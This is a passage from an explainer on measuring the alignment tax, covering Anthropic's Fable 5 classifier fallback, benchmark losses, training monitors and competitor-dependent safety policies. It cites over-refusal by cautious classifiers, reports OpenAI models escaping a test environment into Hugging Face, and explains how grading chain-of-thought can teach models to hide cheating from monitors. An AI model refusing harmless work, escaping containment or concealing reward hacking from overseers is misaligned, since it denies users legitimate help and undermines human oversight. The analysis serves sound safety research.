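For cybersecurity, Anthropic screens requests in two stages. A probe checks all traffic by reading the activity inside the network as it processes text. Anything suspicious goes to a separate language model, which takes the probe's result into account when it determines whether to block the conversation.

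In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 then answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Programmers who use the model through the API get a refusal by default, but they can choose to have Opus 4.8 try the request.

The classifiers also cover biology and chemistry, the development of leading AI models, and distillation, which here means collecting a model's answers to train a rival. At launch, Anthropic said it had made the classifiers cautious so that it could release the model sooner, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8. Across all subjects, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, and Anthropic said Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in the rest.

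The safeguards can reduce performance and also cost users money. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that rerouted requests still count towards the bill.

### What Fable 5 lost on general tests

Anthropic published scores for both forms on four tests of programming and computer use. The two SWE-bench tests use real problems from software projects. In OSWorld-Verified, the model operates a computer, and in Terminal-Bench 2.1 it works by typing commands.

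| Test | Mythos 5 (baseline) | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 | 0.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5 | 95 | 88.6 | 0.5 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 | 0.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 | 3.7 |

The taxes on the SWE-bench tests are small enough to be rounding error, because Anthropic reports Fable 5's scores as whole numbers. Someone who wants ordinary bugs fixed loses almost nothing to the safeguards, and Fable 5 still scores about 11 points higher than Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro.

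On Terminal-Bench, the classifiers stepped in during 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. If Fable 5 had scored like Mythos 5 on the other 79.1% and like Opus 4.8 on these, its score would have been

$$0.791 \times 88.0 + 0.209 \times 82.7 = 86.9$$

The predicted tax is therefore 1.1 points, but the measured tax is 3.7. The safeguards affected about a fifth of the trials and removed about 70% of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8.

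### Why the loss was larger than predicted

The prediction assumes that Opus 4.8 is as far behind Mythos 5 on the flagged trials as it is on the whole test, which is 5.3 points. If the safeguards affect only flagged trials, the tax is

$$\text{tax} = f \times (m - o)$$

where f is the share of trials flagged, m is the score Mythos 5 would get on those trials, and o is the score after fallback. With f at 0.209, a tax of 3.7 requires a gap of 17.7 points on the flagged trials.

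A gap that large is possible because the classifiers flag subjects such as cybersecurity, where Mythos 5 can be much better than Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 were 17.7 points behind on flagged trials and only 2.0 points behind on the rest, its average deficit would still be 5.3 points. The flagged tasks would have to lower Opus 4.8's score more than Mythos 5's, since tasks that lowered both scores equally would leave the gap unchanged.

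Switching models partway through a task may also lower the score. Opus 4.8 continues half-finished work it didn't plan, and it may spend time working out Mythos 5's approach. Anthropic could check this by running Opus 4.8 on the flagged tasks from the beginning and comparing the results with those from the runs it took over.

Agents' Last Exam, an independent test of long tasks, provides a little evidence on this. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. When the safeguards diverted work to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. Opus 4.8 doesn't seem to have done badly with the work it took over, although the diverted tasks may have been easier.

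Chance could also explain the unexpected loss on Terminal-Bench. Anthropic ran Mythos 5 five times on each of the test's 89 tasks, for 445 trials. If Fable 5 also had 445 trials, and every trial were an independent pass or fail, the standard error of the difference (its typical chance error) would be about 2.3 points. The gap between the predicted and measured scores is 2.6 points, only slightly more. Scores can also vary between runs of the same model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81% when the test's maintainers ran it and 83% when Anthropic repeated the run with the same settings.

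Results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which were released in September 2026 and also share weights, make chance a less convincing explanation for the whole tax. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer set of 66 tasks, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. This tax of 5.1 points is about twice the standard error of the difference. The older pair scored 45% and 42% on the same test, a tax of about 3 points.

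All three differences on the Terminal-Bench tests are positive, so at least part of the tax is probably real. The newer test also includes computational biology, a subject the classifiers cover. But Anthropic doesn't report the share of Terminal-Bench 4.0 trials that fell back, so the mixture calculation can't be repeated for that test.

### A tax concentrated in cybersecurity and biology

Anthropic doesn't report separate cybersecurity scores for Fable 5. The classifiers triggered consistently on all the cybersecurity tests, so Anthropic treats Fable 5's performance as nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. On ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a working attack on the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts.

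The June results also have no separate ProgramBench score for Fable 5. In this test, a model gets a finished program without its source code and must write new code that behaves the same way. Programmers have harmless reasons to do this, but attackers use similar skills to study software, and the cyber classifiers block the task.

The table estimates the tax by assuming that Opus 4.8 does all the work on each test. The ProgramBench scores are ranges because Anthropic reported results for one to five working sessions per task.

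| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Estimated tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, share of attack steps achieved | 78 | 40 | 38 |
| OSS-Fuzz, new flaws developed far enough to write to memory | 32.4 | 18.2 | 14.2 |
| CyberGym, known flaws reproduced | 83.8 | 78.1 | 5.7 |
| ProgramBench | 84–93 | 79–88 | about 5 |
| BioMysteryBench, hard biology problems | 46.1 | 40 | 6.1 |

The biology estimate is less certain than the cyber ones because Anthropic says only that most biology requests fall back. Assuming that Opus 4.8 does everything also leaves out any work done before the classifiers trigger, which took 27 turns on average on ExploitBench.

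Averaging over all users hides these losses. Suppose 2% of a company's requests resemble ExploitBench and the rest never trigger the classifiers. The company's average tax is 0.02 × 38, or about 0.8 points, but its security team's tax is 38 points.

Not all of the 38 points should count as a tax, because the safeguards are supposed to stop people from attacking software. But a security team might build the same attack to prove that a flaw is serious and needs fixing. The benchmark score is the same in either case, so separating the intended loss from the tax would require knowing who is asking and why. Anthropic tries to do this through trusted access programs, which give vetted users the model with some safeguards lifted and so remove the part of the tax those safeguards caused.

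The size of the tax also depends on what replaces a blocked answer. Vals AI, an independent testing company, scored Fable 5 twice on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports an accuracy of 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. Opus 4.8 must therefore have supplied correct answers to about 38% of all the questions. Replacing Fable 5's blocked answers with Opus 4.8's made little difference to the score because these questions are no longer hard for either model. On ExploitBench, the replacement is much weaker.

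Counting refusals as failures lowered the score on Vals AI's overall index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. A customer who saw only the index would not know that a chemist using the API without fallback might get no answer to many questions.

### Why outside testers struggled to measure it

Independent testers couldn't run the baseline because Mythos 5 was not public. When they tested Fable 5, they often had trouble telling which model had answered. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers who used it had to search the logs to separate the two models' work.

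Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, allowed fallback and published combined scores. It recorded fallback in about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions. The rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, but only 2% on GDPval-AA, which tests office and other professional work.

Subtracting an independent score for Fable 5 from Anthropic's score for Mythos 5 probably overstates the tax, because most of the gap seems to come from differences in how the two organisations ran the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a score of 53%, and Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a score of 59.0% without tools, a gap of 6 points. If only 9% of the questions fell back to Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 would have to beat Opus 4.8 by about 67 points on those questions to produce that gap, but its lead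 on the whole test is about 9 points.

The results from Agents' Last Exam are also hard to interpret. Its testers reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. But the pass rates of 22.8% for untouched tasks, 17.6% for diverted tasks and 22.0% overall imply that only about 15% were diverted. The testers may have defined a refusal differently from a diversion.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because it didn't want to expose its private questions. Anthropic required users to let it keep their requests and the model's answers for 30 days.

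Even a carefully recorded fallback rate depends on whether the tester counts tokens, turns, or whole tasks. Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models produced about 4% of Fable 5.1's output tokens on its index. This can't be compared directly with the 8% of tasks that fell back for Fable 5, since a task may fall back for only a few words. When Anthropic tested teams of Fable 5.1 agents on ProgramBench, 72% of the attempts included at least one turn by the fallback model, but those turns made up less than 1% of all turns.

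### How the tax changes when the classifiers change

A developer can change this tax by adjusting what the classifiers block, without retraining the model. Anthropic let Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but continued to block searches for flaws in compiled programs, which it considers more typical of attackers. Fable 5.1 blocked defensive programming much less often than Fable 5, but more often than Claude Opus 5, a less capable model with looser safeguards.

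The benchmark scores don't show how much performance the looser rules recovered, because Fable 5.1 also has new weights. Anthropic also scored interrupted tasks inconsistently. When safeguards interrupted a task on OSWorld 2.0, a newer computer-use test, it gave Fable 5.1 a zero, but on most other tests it let another Claude model finish the work. A tax measured on OSWorld 2.0 would therefore include the full value of each interrupted task, while a tax measured on those other tests would include only the difference between the two models' scores.

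Fallback can also make a system's behaviour slightly worse. When Anthropic ran its automated behaviour tests on Fable 5.1 with the safeguards on, several scores fell a little because the fallback models were less well aligned. Those models were also less able to help with anything dangerous, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean the whole system was less safe.

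## Can we compare with a system built purely for capability?

A pure-capability system is the more capable model that a developer might have built if the money, researchers and computing power used for alignment had gone to other work. Switching off a safeguard shows only what the existing model can do without it, not how capable that other system would have been.

A system built purely for capability is the baseline closest to what people first meant by an alignment tax, and it resembles Yudkowsky's corner-cutting project. Checkpoints can't replace it because they all come from the responsible project. If engineers spend a month securing the computers before a training run begins, every checkpoint arrives a month late, so the difference between two checkpoints' scores doesn't reflect the delay.

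### Competitiveness

Researchers often discuss the same worry as a question of competitiveness, meaning how well a safe method of building AI compares with less careful ones. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, divides competitiveness into two parts. A method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

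An alignment tax can depend heavily on the job the system does. In imitative amplification, one of the 11 proposals, a model learns to imitate a person who answers questions with the model's help, and the developer repeats the process as the model improves. Hubinger thinks this training could be competitive for general decision-making but not for fine motor control. A company that makes factory robots would therefore give up much more by using it than a company that sells advice.

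Hubinger also notes that reinforcement learning in complicated environments may be much more expensive than training a model to predict text. But this difference doesn't matter if developers can't build anything powerful without reinforcement learning. A pure-capability system is therefore a fair baseline only if it could do the same work as the aligned one.

*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes performance, cost and date, and describes futures in which each matters most. In one, the first AI system to reach a certain level improves so quickly that its owners gain control of the future. A project that takes 100 days longer to build its system loses, even if that system is twice as capable and half the price. In another, AI takes over the economy over several decades, so cost and performance determine which designs spread, and the date hardly matters.

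A commenter on a forum copy of *Three kinds of competitiveness* said that developers can usually trade performance against cost, so the two are effectively one measure. Leike relied on the same idea when he converted a drop in performance into extra compute. The conversion works less well for dates, because more money can't always make up for a delay. According to another comment in the thread, there may even be a tradeoff between cost and date. Some safety methods are fully worked out but need enormous amounts of compute, while vaguer ones need less compute but a lot of slow, cautious testing.

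In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares a safe method with the other available ways of making a system with similar capabilities. In his view, the safe method only has to be competitive enough that nobody else causes an AI takeover by building something less safe, and he allows for aligned systems that run 10% slower or arrive somewhat later.

An alignment tax is an amount, and a method is competitive in this sense if its tax stays below a threshold. A developer that is three months ahead of everyone else would still be ahead after two weeks of alignment work, but not after nine months of it. Both delays are taxes, but only the nine-month delay makes the method uncompetitive.

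Even an enormous alignment tax can be affordable without market competition. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike imagines AI systems that do the alignment research for each new model, using compute worth 1% of the new model's development cost. If aligning those research systems means they need 1,000% more compute, their compute cost rises to 11% of the development cost. That is a lot of money, but the research systems aren't competing for customers.

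### Why nobody has this baseline

The most obvious obstacle is the expense. OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 specialised chips. A version built purely for capability would need another run on that scale and a second group of researchers to make different decisions. The company could not responsibly sell the resulting model, even though it would be very capable.

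Such a run would also conflict with the developer's own rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. A run that deliberately left out alignment seems unlikely to meet that requirement.

Even with unlimited money, nobody could say exactly which system to build, because a developer that skipped alignment work could use the freed staff and compute in many ways. For example, a hypothetical company whose aligned model scores 70 on both programming and writing could have put those resources into either subject.

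| System | Programming | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 70 | 70 |
| Spare resources spent on programming | 74 | 70 |
| Spare resources spent on writing | 71 | 75 |

The tax is 4 points on programming and zero on writing when measured against the programming-heavy system, but 1 point on programming and 5 on writing when measured against the writing-heavy system. Taking the best alternative on each test would give losses of 4 and 5, although no single system could have achieved both scores. The company might also have released the same model at a lower price, in which case the whole tax would be in money.

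The comparison is also difficult because a developer who cared only about capability would still do much of what researchers call alignment, including instruction tuning and RLHF. It would also train against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task, because a programming assistant that cheats on its tests is a bad product.

Work on alignment and work on capability also overlap in the details of training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) credits the model's alignment to several long-running projects, including changes to pretraining and more careful, consistent grading during reinforcement learning. Better grading also gives the model more accurate feedback on ordinary tasks. Separating the resources used for alignment from those used for capability would therefore require dividing single pieces of engineering between the two.

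Some precautions may even save more than they cost. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on cyberattacks escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who estimate that the compute for investigating the attack cost $4 million to $15 million. A developer that cut corners would probably have more incidents like this, and would lose time and customers to them. A baseline without accidents therefore overstates how well a developer would do by skipping alignment.

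Anyone who uses the pure-capability system as a baseline has to specify how the developer would spend the spare resources, which alignment methods it would keep, and what accidents would cost. People will make different assumptions, and experiments can't fully settle which are right. But some of the costs this baseline is meant to include are real amounts of money and time, and developers have published a few.

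### Development costs

Leike roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. This includes spending on researchers, raters, compute and software, which a comparison of the two models' scores leaves out.

The guess is better treated as an upper limit on the cost of restraint than as an estimate. InstructGPT had no harmlessness training, and a company with no interest in safety would have paid for much of the same work. If it would have paid for half of that work, the remaining tax is 2.5–10% of GPT-3's development cost.

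The percentage also may not carry over to newer models. Leike points out that most of the cost did not depend on the model's size, so a model that cost ten times as much to develop could have gone through the same process for 0.5–2% of its cost. But in practice, he says, companies spend more on aligning their more expensive models, for instance through larger teams.

Monitoring models during training is a more recent source of overhead. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which can alert staff. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the compute used for monitoring is roughly 20%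 of the inference compute being monitored, though the share varies widely between workloads.

The 20% overhead applies only to the compute that OpenAI monitors, so it is not the share of OpenAI's total compute that alignment takes. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not disclose how much of its total compute it monitors. If the monitored work used 30% of the total, the overhead would be 0.2 × 30%, or 6% of the total. A company spokesperson also said that customers would not pay for the monitoring, so the overhead appears neither in Astra's benchmark scores nor in its price.

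### Delay

According to Leike, turning GPT-3 into a releasable aligned model took about nine months, partly because the steps typically needed several attempts. By the time he wrote his essay, OpenAI could do the same job fairly well in three months by reusing data and code.

Leike doubts that the delay will keep shrinking. People struggle to judge answers to very hard tasks, so developers will need new methods, such as AI-assisted evaluation, and will have to build the tools for them. The nine months also included work that any chatbot company would have done, so the delay relative to a developer building purely for capability was shorter than that.

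OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026 is a cleaner example because the company stopped work specifically to improve safety. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it secured its research systems and expanded its monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold longer, until 28 August. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

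We can convert a delay into benchmark points if we know how quickly models are improving. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index, and its article *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts recent progress by the best models at about 15 points a year. Write r for the yearly rate, d for the delay in years and s for the share of progress that the delay holds up:

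$$\text{tax} = r \times d \times s$$

If a two-week pause delays all work, the tax is 15 × 14/365 × 1, or about 0.6 points. At any given date, the developer's best model scores about 0.6 points lower than it would have without the pause. The table applies the same rate to Leike's two figures, although the rate was different when OpenAI was working on InstructGPT.

| Delay | Tax if everything waits | Tax if half of progress waits |
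|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 months | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 9 months | 11.3 | 5.6 |

An estimate of 0.6 points is probably too high for OpenAI's two-week pause. Fortune reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products all continued. Researchers may also have used the time to prepare better runs, which would have made up some of the loss later. But the longer hold on the largest run could add to the tax. The estimate also depends on the rate of progress, so two weeks would be worth 1.2 points if models improved twice as fast.

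A company can also finish a model and hold it back. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company did this with GPT-6.1 Astra and acknowledges that its safety requirements slow releases. While a model is held back, customers lose the difference in capability between it and the best model they can use. The company may lose less, because it can still learn from a model it hasn't released.

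### Training methods that developers avoid

Sometimes a developer decides not to use a technique that might make its models more capable. Comparing checkpoints can't measure any capability lost this way, because none of them was trained with the technique.

OpenAI's grading policy is a recent example. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores each attempt. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a September 2026 guideline that graders should not be able to see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If a grader punishes a written plan to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing the plan down, and people who monitor the model by reading its reasoning would miss the cheating.

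The policy may reduce capability somewhat, because a grader that reads the reasoning can give more detailed feedback. It could give partial credit for a sound method with a small error, or mark down a lucky guess. But readable reasoning is useful for more than safety. Engineers use it to find out why a model failed, or whether it exploited a mistake in a test, so a developer interested only in capability might follow the same policy. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith lists how much competitiveness developers lose by keeping an AI's reasoning readable among the unknown technical facts that will determine how hard alignment is.

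OpenAI once broke this policy by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* explains that graders saw the chain of thought in some of the reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of whether this had made the models harder to monitor. A developer could measure the effect on capability by repeating one of those runs with the reasoning hidden from the graders, changing nothing else, and comparing the results.

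OpenAI also trains its most capable models without live internet access. A model trained with live access might become better at online research, because stored copies of web pages only partly replace sites that change and respond. Here too, no one has published a run with live access to compare with.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes a related loss that can be measured. It reports that a small model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The small model needs more inference compute, and OpenAI calls the extra compute a "monitorability tax". Both models exist, so a developer can run them on the same tasks and compare how much compute they use.

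### Matched twins at small scale

Nobody can build the pure-capability version of Astra, but researchers can train small models in matched pairs. Comparing a pair only tests the effect of a single alignment measure, but it avoids the argument about how to spend the freed resources because both models get the same resources. Yoon and colleagues made such a pair by giving two copies of a finished raw model different further training. Other researchers have trained both models from scratch, which can reveal losses from alignment work done during pretraining.

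In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered data and others on data with text about dangerous biology filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, and O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt.

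This is good evidence that filtering out one narrow subject need not damage a small model in general, but weaker evidence that it won't affect users whose work is close to that subject. A vaccine researcher needs knowledge that overlaps with the removed text, so a tax is much more likely to appear on their questions than on a test of common sense.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025), by Maini, Goyal and colleagues, tested a larger package of measures on models with 1.7 billion parameters. The team filtered unsafe text, rewrote some of it in a safer form, added examples of refusals and tagged harmful passages so the model could learn to avoid them. The attack success rate fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss on general tests. Because the team applied the measures together, the main comparison gives the tax for the whole package. One measure could have lowered the scores while another raised them.

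Even a carefully trained twin depends on a choice of training data. *Alignment Pretraining* compared 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on different amounts of text about AI behaviour. Adding text about well-behaved AI lowered the rate of misaligned answers to 9%, from 45% for a model trained on the unfiltered mix. But the unfiltered mix includes ordinary web text, which already contains stories and arguments about dangerous AI, so the study also trained a model without text about AI. Either the unfiltered model or the one without AI text could reasonably serve as the unaligned twin, and the two might give different taxes.

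Comparing small twins can miss losses that would appear in a larger model. If a model with 1.7 billion parameters can't solve a hard physics problem, safety training can't make it worse at that problem, but a much larger model could have the ability and lose it. Training from scratch is also too expensive to repeat many times, so it's difficult to tell a tax of half a point from chance.

Canale gives a mathematical reason for caution. He treats the burden of alignment, such as the effort or lost capability needed to reach a safety target, as something that grows with model size N in proportion to $N^{\alpha}$, with a different exponent α for each risk. If several burdens add up, the slow-growing ones can dominate in small models and the fast-growing ones in large models. Suppose the total burden, with N in billions of parameters, is

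$$B(N) = 10N^{0.5} + 0.1N^{1.5}$$

The burden is 10.1 at 1 billion parameters and 34.8 at 10 billion. Extrapolating a single power law from those two results gives about 413 at 1,000 billion parameters, but the formula gives about 3,479. The extrapolation is too low by a factor of more than eight, even though the power law fits both small models perfectly.

Canale found a hint of this in a pilot study of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The compute needed to correct risky attitudes in a model's answers grew roughly as $N^{0.48}$ over the whole range, and faster among the larger models, with an exponent approaching 1. He measured compute rather than lost capability, and he makes no claim about the most capable current models.

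The early RLHF results are evidence against extrapolating from small models to large ones, since Bai and colleagues found a tax in their small models but not in their large ones. The small pretraining studies can therefore help show whether a particular measure necessarily does damage, but they can't be used to estimate the size of the tax for a model like Astra.

A developer could get closer by splitting a large model's training at a late stage. It could copy one checkpoint and give both copies the same short period of reinforcement learning, changing only one thing, such as whether the grader sees the model's reasoning. This would use far less compute than a second full run, and the developer could keep both copies in a secured environment. The comparison would miss any capability lost before the split, as well as staff costs and delay, but the developer could estimate those last two from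 its accounts and project records.

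## What does comparison with a competitor's product measure?

Unlike a system built purely for capability, a competitor's product exists, and anyone can buy and test it. Customers will also switch to it if the aligned product disappoints them. Someone choosing a programming assistant wants to know whether another company's model fixes more of their bugs for the same money. They have no reason to ask how well a model would have scored without its safety training.

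With this baseline, the alignment tax is the rival's score minus the aligned product's score. If the rival is far enough ahead, customers leave, and the company that did more alignment work has less money to continue it. The gap to the best less-restricted rival can therefore determine whether alignment remains commercially viable, but it is a poor measure of how alignment affected the model.

### Leike's market argument

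Leike sets out this argument in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He imagines that every company has a roughly equally capable pretrained model. One company aligns its model more thoroughly and loses some performance on a particular capability. Customers who need that capability then have a reason to move to a company whose model is less aligned but better at it.

Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in such a market. He converts lost performance into extra compute, so a 10% tax means customers pay about 10% more for the same result. A business that spends $1.1 million a year on the aligned model could get the same work from the rival for $1 million. He adds that switching is particularly easy for models that programmers use through an API. Often the programmer only has to change a little code and repeat some tests.

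The 10% figure is Leike's judgement about how customers behave, not a measurement, and it matters only if the cost reaches the customer. OpenAI, for example, has said it won't charge customers for its new monitoring, so comparing products will miss that cost unless it eventually affects OpenAI's prices or release dates.

Leike's example is DALL·E 2, which fewer people adopted than the less restricted Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. He warns that this is only a correlation. Some of the other differences between the products were large. For instance, anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it for free, while OpenAI at first made people join a waiting list for DALL·E 2.

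The adoption figures also can't show how many people would have stayed with DALL·E 2 if it had been less restrictive. OpenAI could have found out by loosening the restrictions for a random group of users, but that would have compared DALL·E 2 with the same model without its safeguards, not with a competitor.

### What the gap contains

Write $t_A$ for the points that the aligned product lost to its own alignment, $t_R$ for the points that the rival lost to its own, and g for the rival's lead if neither company had done any alignment. Then

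$$\text{measured tax} = t_A - t_R + g$$

Under Leike's level playing field, $g$ is zero. If, in addition, the rival has lost nothing to alignment, the measured tax equals $t_A$, the loss that alignment caused. Otherwise the measured tax can be much too high or much too low.

In the made-up example below, the rival would have scored 78 without alignment and scores 75 with it. The table compares two other companies with this rival.

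| Company | Score without alignment | Loss to alignment | Product's score | Measured tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 90 | 8 | 82 | −7 |
| Trailing | 66 | 1 | 65 | 10 |

The leading company lost eight times as many points to alignment, yet its measured tax is negative. A large enough lead will make the measured tax negative, and a large enough deficit will make it positive, regardless of how many points the company lost to alignment. The leading company's managers can still use the −7 to see that their product could lose almost seven more points before the rival caught up on this test.

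Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has often sacrificed revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more sceptical. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a short-term loss and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times it has little choice. Comparing Anthropic's products with its rivals' can't show how much lead it gave up, because nobody knows how large the lead would have been without any such sacrifices.

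Many differences between companies have nothing to do with alignment:

- A company with more computing power can train a larger model, or let it work longer on each question.
- One company may have bought or collected training data that the other lacks.
- Better researchers can get more out of the same chips and data.
- The newer product usually benefits from several months of extra progress.
- A higher price can pay for more compute per answer, while a company trying to win customers may sell a strong model at a loss.
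- The test harness, meaning the prompts, tools and software around a model during a test, may suit one model better. Such differences probably caused most of the gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Humanity's Last Exam.

A comparison of Anthropic's Fable 5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reflects all of these differences, as well as the effects of OpenAI's alignment training. Every large AI company does some alignment training. If similar training lowers both models' scores by 5 points, the losses cancel out in the comparison.

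A product usually has several competitors, and the best one for programming may not be the best one for writing. Unlike with a pure-capability baseline, it is fair here to use the highest competitor score on each test, because a customer can buy one product for programming and another for writing.

### Partial corrections

Matching the products on price can make the comparison fairer. Suppose the aligned product scores 70 at 10 cents a task and the rival scores 74 at 20 cents. With one attempt each, the tax is 4 points. If the customer can check the answers, and a second attempt raises the aligned product's score to 76, the tax at 20 cents a task is −2 points. This is a good comparison for a customer, but prices also depend on how much profit each company wants.

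Comparing models trained with the same amount of compute would remove the advantage of a bigger training run. But companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and the models can still differ in their data and their developers' skill.

Matching on date requires choosing which date to match. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to improve safety. At Epoch AI's rate of about 15 index points a year, a six-week delay amounts to a loss of up to 1.7 points. Comparing the delayed model with rivals released in the same month would include this loss, while comparing it with rivals that began pretraining in the same month would not.

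Researchers could try to adjust for all these factors at once by fitting a statistical model to many products. But only a few companies build leading models, and each company's safety practices tend to be similar across its products. If the most careful company also has the best engineers, the analysis can't separate the effects of care and skill.

Open-weight models allow a closer match, because researchers can choose products that started from the same raw model. West and Potts tested two such products, Meta's Llama-Instruct and another developer's full Tulu model, both built from Llama-3.1. With Tulu as the competitor, the tax on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-Instruct is 16.5 points in rock paper scissors and 4.4 points in hide and seek. Architecture and pretraining can't explain these gaps, but the two developers' later training differed in many ways, only some of which concerned safety.

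OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* points to another possible basis for matching closed models. In November 2026, OpenAI said it would publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which it called its closest approximation to a model's IQ. If rivals also published perplexity for their raw models, researchers could compare products whose raw models were about equally strong, which would come close to Leike's level playing field. The companies would first have to agree on the test text and how to divide it into tokens, since both affect the result.

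Comparing refusals separately from skill would help with any pair of products. Suppose two products get the same set of legitimate requests:

| Product | Requests refused | Accuracy on the rest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned product | 8% | 85% | 78.2 |
| Rival | 1% | 79% | 78.2 |

The measured tax is zero. But the aligned product would score about 84 if it refused only 1% of the requests and the refused ones were no harder than the others. Its extra refusals therefore lost it about 6 points, and its greater skill made up for that loss. A developer who saw only the total might not realise there was anything to fix.

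### Competitor clauses in safety policies

At least two leading developers have made some of their safety commitments depend on what their rivals do. Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks used to set the same standard whatever other companies did. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level.

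Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in February. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. An appendix describes three situations and what Anthropic will do in each.

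| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
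| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt for similar or less effort or cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

In version 3.0, Anthropic's working test for "highly capable" is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The commitments in the first two rows therefore don't cover ordinary releases.

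The appendix doesn't commit Anthropic to delaying in the situation that worries Leike, where a less careful rival is level with Anthropic or close behind. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. The six-week delay is some evidence that Anthropic means this, since Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. But outsiders can't hold Anthropic to a pause it has only said it would consider.

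The first commitment would also make the tax hard to see. Suppose Anthropic is 12 weeks ahead of a rival and needs 20 weeks to make a highly capable model safe. The commitment would end within 12 weeks, once the lead was gone, leaving at least 8 weeks of safety work. A comparison with the rival at that point would show a tax of about zero, even though Anthropic had given up its whole lead.

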